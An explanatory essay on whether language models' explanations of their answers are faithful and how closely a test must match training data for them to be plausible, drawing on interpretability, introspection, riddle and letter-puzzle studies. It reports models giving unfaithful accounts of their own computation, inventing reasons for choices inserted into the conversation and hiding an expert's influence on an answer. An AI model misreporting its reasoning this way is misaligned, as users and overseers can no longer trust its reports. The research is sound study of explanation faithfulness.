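# Why the explanations language models give depend on how closely a test matches their training data

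## What is a model's explanation, and when does a test match the training data?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large collections of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When a user asks them to explain an answer, they give reasons, such as that a sum comes to 95 because you carry the 1, or that an essay earns a B because its second half loses focus. These reasons usually read well, but researchers disagree about how much they are worth as evidence. Some researchers argue that this depends on the training text. In their view, a model produces a convincing explanation when a question resembles that text, and otherwise assembles one from words that usually go together.

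### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the typical vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The software turns each token into a long list of numbers, and the network adjusts that list based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" near "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" near "deposited". The network therefore does more than count which words appear side by side, and any claim about word associations has to account for that.

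To write text, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it picks a special end token. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares each step to rolling a die with billions of sides, on which likelier words have more sides. The model writes explanations by the same process as any other text.

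The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens from the ones before it, and after each prediction the training program changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to make the real next token a little more likely. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably treat a question as something to answer. Instruction tuning trains the model in the same way on requests paired with good responses. OpenAI's early InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 such examples, all written by people, according to Barolo. The model is then trained on human preferences. People compare several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict which answer they will like, and the training program changes the language model's weights to make answers that the second network scores highly more likely.

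The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a newer method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers use it for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. It can be powerful. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training that rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

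Pre-training favours likely text, preference training favours text that people like, and training with verifiable rewards favours correct results. None of these stages rewards an explanation for describing the computation that produced the answer, though a model might still learn to describe its own workings as a by-product.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A rationale is the set of reasons a model states for an answer. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so these steps can change the answer. A post hoc explanation is one the model gives after the answer is fixed. For example, if a user reads an answer and then asks for the reason, the model's reply cannot have influenced that answer.

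An explanation written after the answer is post hoc, but one written before it can be too, because a model can write ten steps towards an answer that it would have given anyway. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe a check devised by Lanham and colleagues, in which researchers cut the chain of reasoning off partway and ask the model to answer at once. If the model gives the same answer however early the chain is cut, the chain was probably post hoc.

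The steps a model writes do sometimes affect its answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on adding numbers of up to six digits. The study compared versions of the model taken after instruction tuning, after preference training and after training on verifiable rewards. Dalton gave each version chains of thought written by the others and asked for the final answer. All three versions did better with chains from the last stage than with chains from the earlier two, so the text itself must have contained something a model could use. Only the last version did significantly better by writing steps than by answering directly (by 6.2 percentage points), and its gain was not significantly larger than that of the first. These results cover one small model and one task, but they are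 enough to rule out the idea that a chain of thought never affects the answer.

### Plausible and faithful

Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding" and, following Jacovi and Goldberg, faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Neither property guarantees correctness, since a plausible explanation may be false and a faithful one may accurately describe mistaken reasoning.

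A model's explanation can differ from its computation even for simple addition. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while a parallel path worked out the exact last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 and carry the 1. That method is correct and gives 95, but it does not match the computation the researchers had traced.

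Anthropic suggests this is because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do sums without any such guide. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even for short prompts, so the evidence for the two paths is stronger than the evidence that Claude does nothing like carrying.

### What counts as a match

Train-test match means how closely a test resembles the training data, and a test can be close in one respect and distant in another. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) define mismatch formally as a distance between two probability distributions, and they separate three respects in which a test can differ: task, format and length. The task is the operation the question calls for, and even a new combination of familiar operations counts as a departure. Format is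 how the question is laid out, and length covers both the text and the number of reasoning steps. Given the argument of Schröder and colleagues, we must also consider wording, meaning whether the test uses the same tokens, in much the same order, as text the model has seen.

In a riddle found all over the internet, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. If the second "Sunday" is changed to "Monday", the trick disappears, because a man who arrives on Sunday and stays one night leaves on Monday. The new version matches the original almost perfectly in wording, format and length, but the task is now to count days rather than spot a trick.

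In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, asking for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also gave the pairs to 100 adults.

| | Genuine riddles, correct | Altered riddles, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when a plain reading would have been enough. Here, the close match to the original wording made the models do worse. A direct test of memorisation gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost verbatim. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail the altered version.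 This is much stronger evidence linking the failures to the training text than the accuracy gap alone.

Two details limit the result. All the models answered without their extended reasoning modes, so the figures describe what a model writes more or less immediately. One of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did switch to a plain reading on the large majority of altered riddles, so the failure is not inherent to language models.

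In most studies, researchers have to guess how closely a test matches the training data. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually keep the details of their training data private, as Barolo notes, so an outsider can only infer that a famous puzzle was in it. Researchers have worked around this in several ways. Zhao and colleagues train models from scratch on artificial strings of letters, which gives them full control over the match, but these models are very different from chatbots. Dalton used a model whose later training data is public and searched it for the test sums. Fascendini's team checked whether a model could recite a text, which can show that it has seen the text but not that it hasn't.

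### The claim in four parts

The argument about training text and explanations breaks down into four statements.

1. Models learn to explain from the explanations that people wrote in the training text.
2. Where a test closely matches the training data, the explanations that result are plausible.
3. Away from a match, word associations take over from the meaning of the question.
4. A model's rationales are therefore not straightforward psychological data, either about people or about the model itself.

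Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) propose the first as a hypothesis in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, and Anthropic's guess about the carried 1 is an instance of it. The statement about word associations is the most contested of the four, and its clearest defence comes from Schröder and colleagues. They argue that because a model receives everything as token sequences, we should expect what it has learned to carry over to similar token sequences, but not necessarily to similar meanings. They tested this on moral judgements, using a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and "to shave him" at 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at −3.90 and −3.82.

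That is a striking miss over one letter, but it concerns ratings, and we would need separate evidence to extend the finding to rationales. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the researchers found the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness active each time, though the words have almost nothing in common. Part of that network therefore tracks meaning across very different tokens. The claim that models have only word associations to rely on seems too strong, and the open question is when those associations outweigh meaning.

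The conclusion about psychological data could also hold even if the statement about word associations is false. Adding 36 and 59 is about as familiar as a task can be for a model, and Claude's explanation was still unfaithful. If that is typical, rationales are poor evidence about a model's workings even when the test closely matches the training data.

### Two readings of the failure

If word associations do take over, the explanations could change in one of two ways. They may become less plausible, rambling or contradicting themselves so that a reader can tell something is wrong. Or they may stay as plausible as before but lose their connection to the facts or to the answer they are meant to support. In the first case, people who rely on the model can notice the problem by judging whether an explanation is convincing. In the second, that judgment won't warn them.

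A model's explanation can ignore the facts in the question, or it can fail to support the model's answer. A model that explains the Monday version by saying the horse is called Sunday gives a reason that fits its answer but ignores the question. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models facing a new combination of operations sometimes wrote every reasoning step correctly and then gave a wrong final answer.

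Much of the early evidence suggests that models' explanations stay plausible. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) turned 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants and found that models confidently gave memorised solutions, or rationales that no longer fitted the puzzle. Roughly half the steps in the reasoning chains it examined were logically sound, which probably makes the bad ones easier to miss. In a smaller example they call anecdotal, Kunz and Kuhlmann asked a model for 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54, a sum with less common numbers, and it answered 0.8117 (the correct answer is about 0.742). When asked to explain, the model said that the two fractions add up to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117.

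This looks like a worked solution, but doing the addition shows that it is wrong, since 0.7117 and 0.54 make more than 1.25. Whether it seems plausible therefore depends on who is judging it and how carefully they check.

Most experiments in this area report accuracy, and a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar tests is consistent with both possibilities. To tell them apart, researchers need to have people rate how convincing the rationales are on both matched and unmatched tests, and to check separately whether the rationales are true and whether the answers depend on them.

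## Where does a model learn to give plausible explanations?

A model has no separate procedure for explaining an answer it has just given. In the addition experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude for 36 + 59 in one word, and it wrote "95". They then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" The chat software adds this question to the conversation and runs the network over all of it, including the 95. The model then writes the explanation token by token, like any other text. In human writing, a description of a method usually follows a question like "how did you get that?", so the network makes such a description likely.

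Once an answer is part of the input, the model will explain it, whatever it is. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open models to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and to reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the network was in the same state each time and no run could have held its own choice. When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the answers ranged across all ten. If the conversation instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave 8 about 99.9% of the probability. The models also gave reasons for whichever choice a random draw had put into the conversation, and when Shkolnikov had written a reason into the text beforehand, they gave that reason.

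Some models are also more likely to accept a false claim about their own earlier choice when the conversation contains less of their reasoning. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models pick the better of two responses and then told them, calmly, that they had preferred the other one. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this in 1.5% of cases when its written reasons were still in the conversation and in 51.7% when only its choice was, although the choice alone was enough to show that the claim was false. Six of the fifteen models caught nearly every false claim in both conditions, so this is not a general weakness.

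### Sarkar's argument

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's explanation of its own answer has no built-in link to the computation behind that answer. To researchers, explaining an AI system usually means giving facts about its mechanism, such as which training examples, weights or activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) led to an output. When a model explains itself, the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", which produces likely text. If the model cannot access facts about its mechanism while it writes, the text cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the thing it seems to explain.

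On this view, the explanation isn't grounded in the mechanism that produces the answer, even when a single prompt asks for both. Asking for both may improve the answer, and each can affect the other.

Sarkar's main example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing fake court cases generated by ChatGPT. They tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT. Its answer, that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases, came from the same process as the cases themselves and deserved no more trust. Sarkar still thinks such text can be useful, for instance as arguments for a user to weigh, as long as the software doesn't present it as an account of how the model works.

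I think the "if" is the weak point. A model probably can't look up its own training data or weights, but its attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. While it writes the explanation, it can therefore draw on its activations, the numbers it computed at earlier positions, including those that led to the 95, as well as on the visible words. This makes a link between the explanation and that earlier computation possible, but experiments would have to show whether models use it.

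### Can the explanation draw on the earlier computation?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model's explanation can draw on its internal activity. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 usually answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a pattern of activity associated with bread to the network while it read the original sentence. The text was the same, but the model more often accepted the word as intentional. Adding the pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect.

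So the answer depended on an earlier internal state that appeared nowhere in the text, which Sarkar's argument, taken strictly, rules out. But the test also supports Sarkar, because after the model accepted "bread" as its own word, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, when Lindsey had put it there. The link between the model's internal state and what it said about itself held for a yes-or-no question about intention but not for the explanation. It was also unreliable, since in a related test Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an added concept only about 20% of the time.

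Smaller models did worse. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. A simple classifier reading the same activity could detect the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, so these models' answers did not reflect information that was present in their activity. A model that Ferrara trained specifically to report such changes did so almost perfectly. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) had more success with large open models, which could detect that something unusual had happened but often could not identify what it was. The concepts they made up instead tended to be common, concrete ones, as we would expect if models use familiar words when they have little internal information to go on.

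These tests all tamper with a network in ways that ordinary use never does. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used a more natural influence, a sentence saying that an expert had picked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. This sentence made three small open models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked why, the models attributed their answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

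That omission makes the explanations incomplete, but it doesn't show whether the expert's opinion affected them, since a model could use the opinion without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the network's activity and could easily recover the expert's choice from it. Editing that activity seemed to affect the explanation in one model. However, an edit built from scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, though unequal edit sizes make that result hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes that a link is "not established", but does not rule one out.

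Behavioural tests give a more favourable picture. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with other models' explanations of the same answers. In all five model families, the models' own explanations were better for predicting their behaviour. This suggests that self-explanations contain information that other models' explanations lack. However, a model may simply work through the question again in a similar way when it explains its answer. The explanation would then describe the model's usual tendencies without drawing on the computation that produced the answer.

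### What models take from human explanations

If the explanation often doesn't come from the earlier computation, its content and style must come from somewhere else. Kunz and Kuhlmann looked for signs that the content and style come from explanations written by people. They selected 200 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions written by a language model, using a version with answers from GPT-4. They chose instructions where an explanation seemed useful, leaving out requests for poems or for simple facts such as who wrote *Harry Potter*. Three raters judged the answers, and at least two agreed that 137 answers contained an explanation. The table counts the properties that at least two raters found in those 137.

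| Property | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Selective (gives contributing factors) | 79 |
| Illustrative (uses examples, for instance) | 86 |
| Subjective or biased | 1 |
| Misleading | 0 |

People leave causes out of their explanations because a complete list would be useless to most listeners. Someone explaining why eating less beef helps the climate may mention methane from cattle but not deforestation. People also add illustrations to help the listener. To explain why 12 divided by 4 is 3, a person might describe four friends sharing a pizza cut into twelve slices, although they didn't picture a pizza when they did the division. Both habits make an explanation easier to follow, but they can also make it a less accurate account of how the speaker reached the answer.

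GPT-4 also gave explanations about as often as the raters said they would themselves, in 64.3% of cases against 62.5%. The difference was larger for mathematics, where GPT-4 explained 19 of 26 answers and the raters would have explained 11. The raters were imagining a question from a friend, whereas GPT-4 seems to have answered more as a textbook would. This is equally consistent with GPT-4 having learned from written explanations and with the people who trained it having preferred answers that showed the working.

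That ambiguity affects the whole study. A sample of GPT-4's answers can show what its explanations are like, but not where it learned to write them. OpenAI has not published the training data, and the study has no comparison model that saw fewer human explanations. People also didn't answer the same 200 instructions, so we can't tell whether their explanations would have had these properties to the same degree. Any short, helpful explanation has to leave things out, so a model could become selective because brief answers got better ratings. The measure of selectivity is also loose, since raters judged whether an explanation listed contributing factors, and it can do that without omitting any. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest studying a model with public training data. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on text with most of the explanations removed.

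The absence of misleading explanations is weak evidence that GPT-4's explanations are reliable. A language model wrote the instructions, so they probably resemble the text such models learn from, and GPT-4 was likely to answer them correctly. That left few chances for a misleading explanation, such as one that argues for a wrong answer. The raters also could not check whether an explanation matched GPT-4's computation.

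Models probably learn to give plausible explanations only partly from the human explanations in their training text. Agarwal and colleagues credit both the breadth of that text and later training on human feedback for models' ability to sound convincing. People comparing two answers can tell which explanation is clearer, but not which one matches the network's activity, so they may prefer a clear but false account of the computation to a clumsy but accurate one. Feedback may also remove some human habits. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that GPT-4's explanations are so rarely subjective because its developers trained it to avoid bias.

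### Learning to add and learning to explain addition

Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude's two paths to 95 in terms of features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. The rough path runs from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for a sum near 92. The exact path runs from features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they favour 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

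Claude's explanation, the schoolbook method, is partly right. The network appears to have memorised the sum of 6 and 9. But the explanation leaves out the rough estimate and includes a carrying step that the researchers did not find. They repeated the trace in the conversation where they had asked for the explanation and found the same features behind the 95. They did not trace the words of the explanation, so we don't know how the network composed them.

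The same features are also active in other kinds of text, which may help explain how the mismatch arose. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active on tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic references. In one reference, the network had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the network was using the feature to add.

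Nobody writes out the addition next to a journal reference. To predict the year, the network needed some way of getting the right digits, and training rewarded any method that worked. Text that explains addition, on the other hand, usually describes carrying, and there training rewarded the network for predicting that description. This makes Anthropic's account of the mismatch more convincing, but the researchers did not test it by changing the training data. (People, too, may explain themselves using shared ideas about what usually causes what.)

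Other models may add differently. The tracing method gave its developers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and proposed that the models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and notes that researchers have no unified account of how language models do basic arithmetic.

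The schoolbook explanation would be closer to the truth for a model that works digit by digit, but that model might still be repeating a textbook and be right by chance. To rule this out, Lindsey requires a self-description to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would change if the internal state it describes were different. For addition, researchers would have to show that two models with different methods give different explanations, or that changing one model's method changes its explanation.

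### Arguing for and against the same answer

A model can also argue convincingly both for and against the same answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and used one correct and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each of the 200 answers. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued for this answer on the grounds that a bedroom is a private space, and against it on the grounds that people in many households share bedrooms.

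The researchers then collected 3,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), from people who saw an answer with the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. The table shows how far the average moved from ratings collected without any argument in an earlier study.

| Argument shown | Correct answers, Social IQA | Correct answers, CommonsenseQA | Wrong answers, Social IQA | Wrong answers, CommonsenseQA |
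|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Arguments against correct answers had the largest effect. On Social IQA, they lowered readers' average rating of those answers from about 4.1, just above "likely", to 2.7, which is below "plausible". Arguments for wrong answers raised the average rating of those answers by nearly half a point, to about 2.8, still just below "plausible".

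People rated correct answers lower when they saw arguments for them than when they saw no arguments. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this to mean that it is no better than plausible. Some of the drop could also reflect differences between studies, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier one. The ratings with arguments for and against an answer came from the same study, so comparing them avoids this problem. Ratings were between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher with an argument for the answer than with one against it, for both correct and wrong answers.

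The researchers told GPT-4o which side to argue, so these arguments are not its reasons for any answer it gave. They show that a convincing reason proves little by itself, partly because a writer can choose which facts to mention. Some bedrooms are private and others are shared, so a writer can support either side without stating anything false. A reader who sees only one of the two arguments can't tell from it which answer the model would have given, let alone how it would have reached that answer.

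The questions were all about everyday life, which the training text covers thoroughly. The researchers had picked GPT-4o because readers in a small trial found its arguments more believable than those of three other models. Both conditions favour persuasive writing, so the ratings don't measure how convincing a model's arguments would be on an unfamiliar subject.

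## What happens to a model's reasoning steps when a task departs from its training data?

Zhao and colleagues train small models from scratch on artificial strings of letters, so they know exactly which tasks were in each model's training data. In their test environment, DataAlchemy, a task is an operation on a short string.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

Most of the experiments use two operations. Rotating replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Shifting moves the first letter to the end. A question gives a string and names two operations to carry out in order. The model writes the result of the first operation as its chain of thought, and then the answer. If the question is to rotate APPLE and then shift it, the correct chain of thought is NCCYR and the correct answer is CCYRN.

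A program can compute every correct chain, so Zhao and colleagues can score responses automatically. Their strictest score, exact match, counts a response as correct only if every letter is right. The table gives this score for the full chain (the intermediate string and the answer) at four degrees of mismatch.

| Degree of mismatch | Example of training | Example of test | Full chain correct |
|---|---|---|---|
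| None | rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% |
| One known operation and one new one | rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| New operation only | rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% |

The two scores of 0% are weaker evidence than they look because the questions name each operation by an arbitrary label. A model trained only on rotation has never seen the label for shifting, and the questions don't define it, so a person who had studied the same examples couldn't answer either.

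The new combination is the real test of reasoning, because the training data showed both operations, each in first and second place, so anyone who understood them could easily shift twice. The models almost never managed it, and even the 0.01% they got right is a coincidence. Rotating and shifting have the same effect on some strings, such as ANAN, which both turn into NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the score in the table. Zhao and colleagues also report that the successes disappear when they exclude these strings.

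### Correct steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

Separate scores for the intermediate string and the answer show how the models went wrong.

| Training | Test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
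| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

A score of 100% for the steps means only that the models carried out the first operation correctly, because a chain with two operations has only one intermediate string. They got the second operation wrong. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a model that had only seen a rotation followed by a shift had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first rotation, but then shifted that to HFCU instead of rotating it back to HUSP.

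The training data may explain this. For the models tested on rotating twice, every training example that began with a rotation continued with a shift. A model could ignore the second label whenever the first was "rotate" and never make a mistake in training. The same is true of the models tested on shifting twice, with the operations swapped. The examples fitted a general rule and this narrow one equally well, and the models learned the narrow one. This is a weakness, but the models had only three combinations to learn from, and more variety would have ruled out the narrow rule.

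The opposite pattern, wrong steps with a right answer, occurs because rotating changes the letters and shifting changes only their positions, so the order doesn't affect the result. Rotating APPLE and then shifting it gives NCCYR and then CCYRN. Shifting first and then rotating gives PPLEA and then CCYRN. A model that has only seen rotate–shift will write NCCYR where the correct step is PPLEA, and still arrive at CCYRN. Anyone who checked only the answer would miss the error.

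These chains depart from the instructions, but they may still match the model's computation, since the model may really have rotated first and shifted second. Zhao and colleagues call the chains unfaithful, which isn't quite the right word if a faithful explanation is one that describes what produced the answer.

To remove the quirk, they added a third operation that reverses the string, which makes the order matter. Shifting APPLE and then reversing it gives AELPP, while reversing and then shifting gives LPPAE. Models trained on one order and tested on the other now got every intermediate string and every answer wrong. Models trained on three of the four combinations of shifting and reversing did slightly better on the fourth. They got the full chain correct in 6.66% of cases when the fourth was shift–shift and 9.19% when it was reverse–reverse. Luck probably explains part of this, because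 a model that reversed and then shifted a four-letter string instead of reversing it twice would still be right about once in 26 tries.

### New letters, lengths and layouts

The models also failed when the operations were familiar but the strings were not. Some were trained on questions that used only the letters A to M. When one of these models was asked to shift NNNQ and then rotate it, its first step was AACE instead of the correct NNQN, using only letters from the familiar half of the alphabet. Exact match fell to zero even when the test strings used familiar letters in an unfamiliar order.

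Changes in length caused the same problem. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 100% on those and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model gave the four-letter answer TYYV instead of TYYDV. Another model, trained only on questions with two rotations, was asked to rotate AABD once, which gives NNOQ. It wrote eight letters of working and then answered AABD, the result of rotating twice.

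To test the effect of layout, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens, and insertions lowered it the most. Some of these edits change more than the layout. In the example they print, the edit removed one of the two operations, leaving a one-step problem, which the model had never seen.

The models struggled with new lengths partly because their training data was so uniform. They did better when the researchers joined several examples and cut the result into blocks, which varied the text's effective length. Padding every example to the same length with blank tokens did not help. Chatbots learn from text of many lengths and kinds, so they should be less likely to learn four letters, or two steps, as a fixed rule.

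### How much new data repairs the failure

Zhao and colleagues then gave some models a little further training on the missing operations. About 15 examples in every 100,000 (0.015%) were enough for the models to learn the new operations quickly. The researchers regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases without giving the model any general ability.

That may understate the result. After so few examples, the model correctly applied the new operations to many strings that the examples did not include, so it must already have had most of what it needed. If the original failure came from a narrow rule that happened to fit the training data, a handful of counterexamples should fix it.

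Failures on new strings were harder to fix with further training than failures on new operations. Training helped when the added strings were close to the test strings, but accuracy stayed at its lowest level when they were three edits apart. The reasoning steps and answers also improved at different rates. At some points in this training, a model could get only the answer right, and at others only the steps, which suggests that it learned the two partly separately.

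### A formula for mismatch

Zhao and colleagues support these results with a formal argument. Their measure of mismatch is the total variation distance between the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$, both over questions paired with their correct solutions:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

Here $A$ can be any set of questions with their solutions, and "sup" means taking the largest difference between the two distributions over all such sets. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, it is one half if the training questions are half rotate–shift and half shift–rotate, every test question is shift–rotate, and the mix of strings is the same throughout.

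The paper then puts a limit on the model's error. Let $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ be the model's average loss (a measure of error) on its $n$ training examples, $R_{\text{test}}$ its expected loss on the test, and $B$ the largest loss possible. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The middle term grows with the mismatch, and the last one allows for an unlucky draw of training examples.

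The formula is too weak to establish that mismatch governs how well chains of thought work, though Zhao and colleagues call it the theoretical foundation for that view. It sets an upper limit on error, and that limit can rise without the error rising. A model that had learned the general rule for combining operations could make no mistakes even at the largest possible mismatch, and the formula would still hold.

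The limit also stops being informative once $\Delta$ reaches one half, because the right-hand side is then at least $B$, and no loss can be larger than $B$. The factor of 2 is unnecessary when losses run from 0 to $B$, and dropping it would keep the limit informative until $\Delta$ reached 1. But that doesn't help with the main experiments. In all three tests with a mismatch, no training question asked for the combination in the test, so the distance is 1. The measure cannot distinguish a new combination of known operations from an operation absent from the training data.

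The paper makes that distinction with a second score, which adds up the new letters, new operations and new combinations in a question. The paper includes a proof that the chance of success falls exponentially as this score rises, but the proof assumes that each novelty multiplies that chance by a fixed factor below one, which is already an exponential fall.

The last term of the formula has a more technical problem. The proof in the appendix uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. That works if the model is fixed before the sample is drawn. Here the model is trained on the same examples used to measure its loss, so those losses are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

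A model that only memorises its training answers has zero training loss, but if the training examples are a small part of all possible questions, its expected loss is close to $B$, even when the test comes from the same distribution. With enough examples, the formula gives an upper limit far below $B$, so it is wrong for this model. Measuring the loss on examples held back from training would fix the argument. Another standard fix adds a term for the number of different models that training could have produced, but in its simplest form that term alone would be larger than $B$ for a network with more weights than training examples.

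The case for the mismatch view therefore rests on the experiments.

### Larger models and tasks with more than one route

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with around 600,000 weights is far too small to support conclusions about reasoning in general, and that the letter puzzles don't require reasoning. Models built for reasoning try several approaches and often write "wait" and change direction, but a letter puzzle has one fixed procedure and gives them no reason to backtrack. Goedecke adds that the paper measures models against an ideal reasoner who doesn't exist, since people also rely on familiar templates.

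In the version published in July 2026, Zhao and colleagues largely answer the objection about size. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch and found the same pattern. They also further trained two existing models, LLaMA3-8B (8 billion weights) and Qwen3-14B-Instruct (14 billion), on letter puzzles with two operations.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
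| Same combination as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One or both operations new | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |

Size alone doesn't solve the problem. But the further training ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of one very narrow kind. That much training might teach almost any model to give a two-step answer whatever the question, so the result may reflect the training more than what these models could do before it. The larger tests also kept the same puzzles, so they don't answer the objection about backtracking. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test people, but Fascendini's team did with their riddles. People handled the altered versions much better than models did, so human reasoners are not always as brittle as Goedecke suggests.

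The game Countdown is a better test of backtracking, because a player has to try and discard many expressions to find one that combines the given numbers into a target. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on this game by reinforcement learning. The trained models could handle more numbers than in training and could build expressions with new structures, though they remained weak at one kind of structure, in which most of the calculation is in the right-hand part of the expression. Their success with longer problems and new structures is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat the chains of reasoning they have seen.

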